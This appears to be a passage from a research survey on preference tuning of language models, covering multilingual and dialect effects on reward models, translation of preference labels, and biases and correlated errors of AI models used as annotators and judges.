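After SFT and DPO, Tülu improved in most of the nine tested languages at finding answers in a passage, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six. Ryan and colleagues attribute Tülu's improvement to non-English examples accidentally included in its training data. Tülu got worse in Bengali, which fits this explanation because only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. But Tülu and Zephyr also started from different pretrained models, and on another reading test no model became significantly worse in any language. Retraining Tülu without the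 non-English examples would test the explanation directly.

Preference datasets that are mostly English can also contain other languages. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), most of the open DPO datasets it examined are 96% to 99% English, but one built for Tülu is about 12% non-English, mainly French and German. Researchers who use such a dataset to study transfer from English therefore need to check which languages it contains.

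### A biased reward model and an unbiased tuned model

Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model behind Starling, the model tuned from OpenChat. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. On average, it ranked the US above every other country except Morocco. For countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking.

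When Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability the Starling language model assigned to each answer, the ranking had little in common with the reward model's and closely matched those of other models built on Mistral. Their explanation is that preference tuning rarely included such questions, so the reward model could not change the language model's answers.

This test measured the probability of fixed sentences, so Starling could still show a bias in answers it writes freely. Developers therefore have to test the reward model and the tuned model separately. The tuned model can be biased even if the reward model isn't, because SFT can introduce a bias before the reward model is used. On 245 survey questions, tuning moved all the chat models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil or Australia.

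### Reward models and African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 benchmark items, each with a prompt and two answers, one known to be better. A program converted all the text to AAL using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

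All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model switched from favouring a refusal to favouring an answer that gave a PIN.

The reward models also scored standard English answers higher than AAL versions of the same answers, even when the prompt was in AAL. This preference doesn't matter when both answers are in standard English, but if a model sometimes writes in AAL, online training could make it do so less often.

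The reward models may have been penalising awkward text rather than AAL itself. AAL speakers had approved the grammar rules, but those who rated text produced by the spelling rules gave it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their standard English equivalents. Six reward models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred AAL and two preferred neither. These texts had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot answers, so the results don't settle whether the models penalise AAL itself.

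A later study also found no consistent preference. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and AAL, with identical answers for both versions. Rewards were higher on average for the standard version of algorithm problems and for the AAL version of logic and planning problems, but all the effects were small. Differences in reward between prompts also cancel out in tuning. The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more serious because it changes which answer gets the higher reward.

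Bias against dialects isn't limited to English. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) cites research in which language models associated Bavarian and Alemannic varieties of German with negative adjectives.

### Replies to people who write in dialect

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten open models through each stage of training. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in six other varieties, including AAL, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and British English. They scored how far the replies matched the user's variety, from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (the replies differed as much as the requests did).

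For British spelling, one typical model scored 0.17 before tuning, 0.12 after SFT and 0.06 after DPO. For AAL, it scored 0.02 before tuning and close to zero after SFT. The model could still write AAL when asked to use the user's variety, producing AAL features at 57% of their rate in authentic text.

Replies that look equally standard can hide differences in what training favoured. To detect these, Kou and colleagues wrote each reply in a dialect version $y_d$ and a standard version $y_s$, and measured how much a training stage changed the log-probability of each per token. With $\hat r$ for that change, and $x_d$ and $x_s$ for the request in dialect and in standard English, they calculated

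$$\big[\hat r(x_d,y_d)-\hat r(x_d,y_s)\big]-\big[\hat r(x_s,y_d)-\hat r(x_s,y_s)\big]$$

A positive value means that training favoured the dialect reply more for a dialect speaker than for a standard English speaker. In all ten models, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish, after adjustment for reply length and initial probability.

That result is tentative because Kou and colleagues chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the analysis they had registered showed a clear effect in only two models. They also tested some varieties on spelling and others on grammar and vocabulary, so social prestige may not be the cause.

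Only 0.81% of the prompts in one model's preference data, and 0.64% in another's, contained recognisable dialect. To test whether more dialect would help, the researchers added pairs in which an AAL or Singlish reply was preferred to its standard version, and repeated DPO on a 1-billion-parameter model. Adding up to 20,000 pairs (14% of the data) made no detectable difference. With 60,000 (a third of the data), the model adapted somewhat more to dialect speakers, but it also used dialect with people who had written in standard English.

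Preference pairs that also showed the limits of dialect use worked better. For dialect speakers, the preferred reply had about as much dialect as the request, and the rejected reply was either standard or exaggerated. For standard English speakers, the standard reply was preferred to the exaggerated one. Trained on these pairs, the small model adapted to dialect speakers without a detectable increase in dialect for others. It still failed three of the five criteria set in advance, partly because it sometimes used dialect after users had asked for standard English. The gain was about a tenth as large on an 8-billion-parameter model.

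People may not want such replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than a standard English one. A safer goal for developers is a model that understands a dialect as well as it understands standard English, rather than one that imitates the dialect.

### What translation does to a label

Developers still translate preference data on a large scale. The makers of *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a Hebrew model, machine-translated 150,000 English comparisons. Machine translation often leaves traces of English phrasing, and sometimes whole English words. If the chosen and rejected answers suffer equally, the label remains valid. Otherwise, the gap between their scores changes:

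$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} - (d_w - d_l)$$

where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the amounts that translation takes off the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose annotators preferred an English answer 60:40, a gap of 0.405, and translation costs it 0.8 more than it costs the other answer. The gap becomes −0.395, so readers of the translation would prefer the other answer about 60:40, but the dataset still records the original choice. The same damage would only reduce a 90:10 preference to about 80:20. Translation is therefore most likely to reverse slight preferences, which single labels don't distinguish from strong ones.

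A perfect translation can also reverse a preference if local norms differ. According to the annotation guidelines in Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues' *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), calling a child "little monkey" is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. An English answer that won for its warm tone could therefore lose once translated into Persian.

The same paper compared translations of answers that had won in English with new answers that a multilingual model wrote directly in each language. GPT-4 preferred the new answers 64% of the time in Arabic, 74% in French and Russian, and 80% in Spanish, but only 43% in Hindi. The new answers came from a different source, so some of this preference may reflect a better model rather than harm from translation. Dang and colleagues' translated pairs have the same ambiguity.

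Translating a test can also distort its scores. *MultiLoKo* (2025) compared questions written locally in 31 languages with questions translated from English. The choice could change a language's average score across models by almost 15 points, although it didn't change how the models ranked. A developer who uses translated questions may therefore identify the best model but misjudge which languages need work.

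### Using translators' corrections as preferences

*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) builds preference pairs from human corrections of machine translations, which avoids carrying English labels into other languages. The corrected translation is the chosen answer and the raw translation is rejected. In one example, the machine left "turncoat" untranslated in a German sentence and the editor changed it to "Verräter". *CAPO* uses 100 such pairs for each of eight languages. Some may contain no information, as one of the two sample pairs in the paper has the same German sentence on both sides.

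They also changed the DPO loss, because they expected multilingual pairs to be noisy. Their version has no starting model and adds a ratio of log-probabilities:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This ratio falls as the model prefers the chosen answer more strongly, because log-probabilities are negative. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −100, the ratio is 0.5. Swapping the two values gives a ratio of 2. With the paper's settings of β = 0.1 and α = 2, the extra term cuts the loss on this wrongly ranked pair from 5.0 to 1.3. The method therefore mainly reduces the loss on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, which could limit the damage from incorrect labels. The paper instead says that the ratio rises with a stronger preference for the chosen answer, which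 reduces the loss on clear pairs.

On a chat benchmark in seven languages, a Llama model tuned this way averaged 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 before tuning. It also beat DPO in French and Japanese, which were not in the training data. The gains are modest, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to 80 prompts per language.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that their method ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 16% more often than DPO did. This comparison disadvantages DPO because it uses each tuned model's raw probabilities, whereas DPO trains changes in probability relative to the starting model.

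### Local prompts and local judgements

Having native speakers write the prompts and judge the answers avoids translation problems. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) did this for Indonesian in *INDOPREF*, a dataset of 522 prompts with answers from five language models. Two groups of native speakers rated each answer for relevance and fluency and picked the best one, which produced 4,099 comparisons. Agreement between the groups was very high (0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency, where 1 is perfect), but there were few annotators, and they came from a narrow range of backgrounds.

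The researchers used the data to test AI judges, not to tune a model, so the results don't show whether training on these Indonesian preferences would improve one. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the answer humans preferred 74% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time with English instructions but only 63% with Indonesian ones, even though the answers were the same. Translations were especially hard to judge, and several judges did worse than chance on them.

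Aakanksha and colleagues tuned models on data in which only the original prompts were local. Native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful requests and marked each as a global harm, which people would recognise anywhere, or a local one. For example, a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't go to school is a local harm because recognising it requires knowing about their exclusion. For the training data in six of these languages, a language model wrote variations on a sample of the requests, two models answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.

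The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers after SFT and DPO, according to GPT-4.

| Harms in the training data | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on examples of local harms alone worked best for both local and global harms. This is encouraging for developers who can collect only a few local examples, but the pattern was weaker when the model had only supervised fine-tuning. Aakanksha and colleagues don't explain why adding examples of global harms made the results worse.

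GPT-4 also missed many harms that native speakers recognised. In a sample of the DPO model's answers, it marked 14% as harmful, while people marked 31%. The paper describes agreement between GPT-4 and people as high. For this model it was 80%, but labelling every answer harmless would have given about 70% agreement. GPT-4 also labelled the training pairs, so it may have marked some harmful answers as preferred.

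English sources sometimes have better information about a culture's norms than sources in its own language. *CARE* (2025), which collected human preferences in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, found that models generally answered questions about a culture better in its own language than in English. But for everyday customs, such as whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the trailers or the film starts, web searches in English returned better information. *CARE* suggests that local people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. Asking them to judge answers could capture this knowledge.

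### Native and translated labels at equal size

We know of no published test that compares native and translated labels on datasets of equal size, although one may exist. For a useful test, researchers would translate a fixed number of English comparisons and train one model on the translations with their original labels. They would train a second model on the same translations, newly labelled by native speakers, so that any difference between the two would come from the labels alone. To measure the effect of the text, they would train a third model on the same number of comparisons, with prompts and answers originally written in the target language. Native speakers would then judge all three models.

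The English labels might be hard to beat in some languages, since Zhang and colleagues obtained gains in *CROCO* with an English-trained reward model. Data for the third model is becoming easier to find. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that collects users' own prompts and votes in French, with plans to gather tens of thousands of each in other European languages.

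## AI models as annotators

Paying native speakers to judge answers is expensive, so many developers have an AI model do the labelling. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent $78 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But using one model as the only judge is like using a single human annotator, because its tendencies affect every label.

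### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions described what each score meant and required it to give a reason for every score. Each set of four answers yields up to six pairs, so the scores produced about 340,000 comparisons.

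The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. It also included GPT-4, which therefore scored some of its own answers.

To compare GPT-4's judgements with human ones, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. With ties allowed, random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 60% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (56%). It matched their majority verdict 69% of the time.

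By this measure, GPT-4 was about as good as another student. On 266 pairs used to evaluate the researchers' own tuned models, GPT-4 gave those models an average win rate of 67% and the students gave them 64%. But these averages were close because larger differences mostly cancelled out. GPT-4's figure was 15 points higher than the students' on one set of prompts and 11 points lower on another.

### Why one judge's errors don't average out

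If 100 annotators each pick the better answer 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. One hundred copies of an AI judge with the same accuracy all make the same mistakes, so their majority verdict is still right only 60% of the time. Running the judge at a higher temperature adds some random variation, but averaging over repeated runs removes only that variation and leaves the shared mistakes.

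Few datasets have 100 labels per pair, but a reward model pools labels from thousands of similar pairs, so the same reasoning applies. If random mistakes reverse 30% of the labels, an 80:20 preference appears in the data as 62:38, which is weaker but still favors the same response. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels at random in four preference datasets and trained four reward models on each. In 14 of the 16 runs, the reward model kept at least 88% of its accuracy. The worst run kept 79%, a loss that would take a model from 70% accuracy to 55%, when guessing would score 50%.

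More labels can't correct a systematic mistake, though, such as always picking the bulleted answer when two answers are close.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. One hundred independent judges ($\bar\phi=0$) count as 100 votes, and 100 copies of one judge ($\bar\phi=1$) count as one.

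Different models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge tended to overrate weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

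### Length, formatting, confidence and self-preference

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models, since superseded, on pairs built so that neither answer was better. In the formatting pairs, both answers had the same content, one with Markdown formatting and the other as plain prose. In the length pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge preferred the formatted answer than the plain one, and the longer answer than the shorter one.

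| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

Formatting was the larger bias for most AI judges. Two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four AI judges between 73% and 97%. The human sample is small, but the gap between the people and most of the models is in the same direction as in earlier work on GPT-4 Turbo.

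Three of the five AI judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI judges favour length. When the extra length was useful because the shorter answer had been cut off, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

The evidence on confident wording is weaker. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident tone, even in wrong answers, among the known biases of AI judges, but describes its size only as "variable".

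Self-preference varies by model. Yang and colleagues had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as similar in quality. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

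Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general style preferences, but because it averages over many other models' styles, a judge that likes numbered lists and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. For preference data, it hardly matters whether a judge favours itself or just a style it shares, because answers that resemble the judge's own get preferred either way.

### How much the annotator adds to the pair

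In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested preference tuning without an annotator. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter chat model. To build their preference data, Tülu 3's developers had used GPT-4o to score answers from much larger models, and the scoring cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion, without having a person or model compare the two. They then also trained on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o.

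| Preference data used for DPO | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o's labels | 63.0 |
| Small-model pairs, larger model always chosen | 63.4 |
| Small-model pairs, with GPT-4o's labels | 62.9 |

The last two rows use the same answers and differ only in the labels, so they give the most direct comparison. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and using its labels changed the average score by only half a point.

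The labels had a clearer effect on style. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer, which Geng and colleagues attribute to AI judges' preference for length. The size rule may be partly responsible for the difference, because its chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and its rejected ones 777. The rejected answers came from the smaller model, which sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. GPT-4o's neutral result in Soumik's length test also suggests that a preference for length may not fully explain the difference.

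A simpler experiment shows how weak answers can improve a stronger model. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two, and the average rose to 81. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4 because SFT trains the model to imitate those answers, whereas DPO extrapolates from the difference between the two answers in each pair.

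The pair of answers therefore determines what a model can learn about, and the label determines which answer it learns to prefer. If one answer is clearly better, most competent annotators will choose it, so it matters little which annotator the developer uses. This may be why an English-trained reward model was good enough for *CROCO*'s Danish data, where it only had to separate the best of 64 answers from one well below average. The annotator matters much more when the answers differ in taste or values. In the Community Alignment experiments, the same sets of varied answers could train a model towards either traditional or secular values, depending on which the labels favoured.

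Geng and colleagues' benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, so they provide little evidence about disputed preferences. They also would not measure the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found after treating a larger model's summaries as preferred. A gap in model size does not always help, either. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made the tuned model worse than the SFT model.

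The size rule can give the wrong label on safety. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to trick into harmful answers than the smaller one. After training on pairs from these two models, the tuned model's score for resisting such tricks fell from 90% to 75%, compared with 79% after training on the original Tülu 3 data.

### Preferences inherited from the pretrained model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on, which already assigns higher probabilities to some answers than to others, rather than from the preference pairs or the annotator. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten open reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual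 achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings to rule out differences in preference data. The gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs on another dataset, offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, which is more than PRISM or HelpSteer3-Preference contains. Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between a reward model built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

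Changing the annotators in a small dataset may therefore have less effect than changing the underlying model. The evidence is limited because the trained reward models were small and the tests used mainly one-word answers. Christian and colleagues also didn't tune chat models with these reward models, and a reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to a chat model tuned with it, as Ryan and colleagues found with Starling's country rankings.

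### Panels of judges

A developer can try to get more independent judgments by combining several AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would have done so on fewer than one.

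On a benchmark of paired chatbot answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Its majority picked the better answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge, but a developer can't tell which judge is best without knowing the correct answers. By the same formula, ten human labels on the sentence questions were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it may miss habits that particular people share.

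*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI models to label online shopping data, had more success with a panel. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and in each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies.

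Both studies measured accuracy on tasks with an accepted answer. When people want different things, a panel's majority vote still produces one pooled preference, whether or not the panel members are independent.

### Written rubrics and simulated personas

Written criteria can make a judge more accurate when combined with other techniques, though the criteria may contribute little of the gain. Soumik gave judges a five-part rubric, had them reason step by step, and ran each comparison again with the answers in reverse order, counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%, the highest of any judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant gain. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, and reversing the order alone raised Gemini Flash's by 4.7.

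Yang and colleagues had AI judges choose the better answer on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference bias by 31.5% on average.

Rubrics also don't make judges independent of one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper specialised judges, all scoring text against written rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors, even when given instructions aimed at that judge's known weaknesses. The study did not establish whether the cause was overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, similar training or disagreement among the human raters.

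Simulated personas are a cheaper way to seek variety. A developer could tell one judge to answer as a retired farmer and then as a religious student, instead of hiring people with those backgrounds. There is little evidence that this works. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature, the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Kohli didn't test personas but notes that they could change the correlation between judges. Elle had earlier tried prompting reward models towards a target group's opinions, but this did not remove the models' biases.

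To show that personas work, researchers would have to compare each persona's choices with those of real people from the same group, on the same pairs. Disagreement between personas would not be enough, because random labels also disagree.
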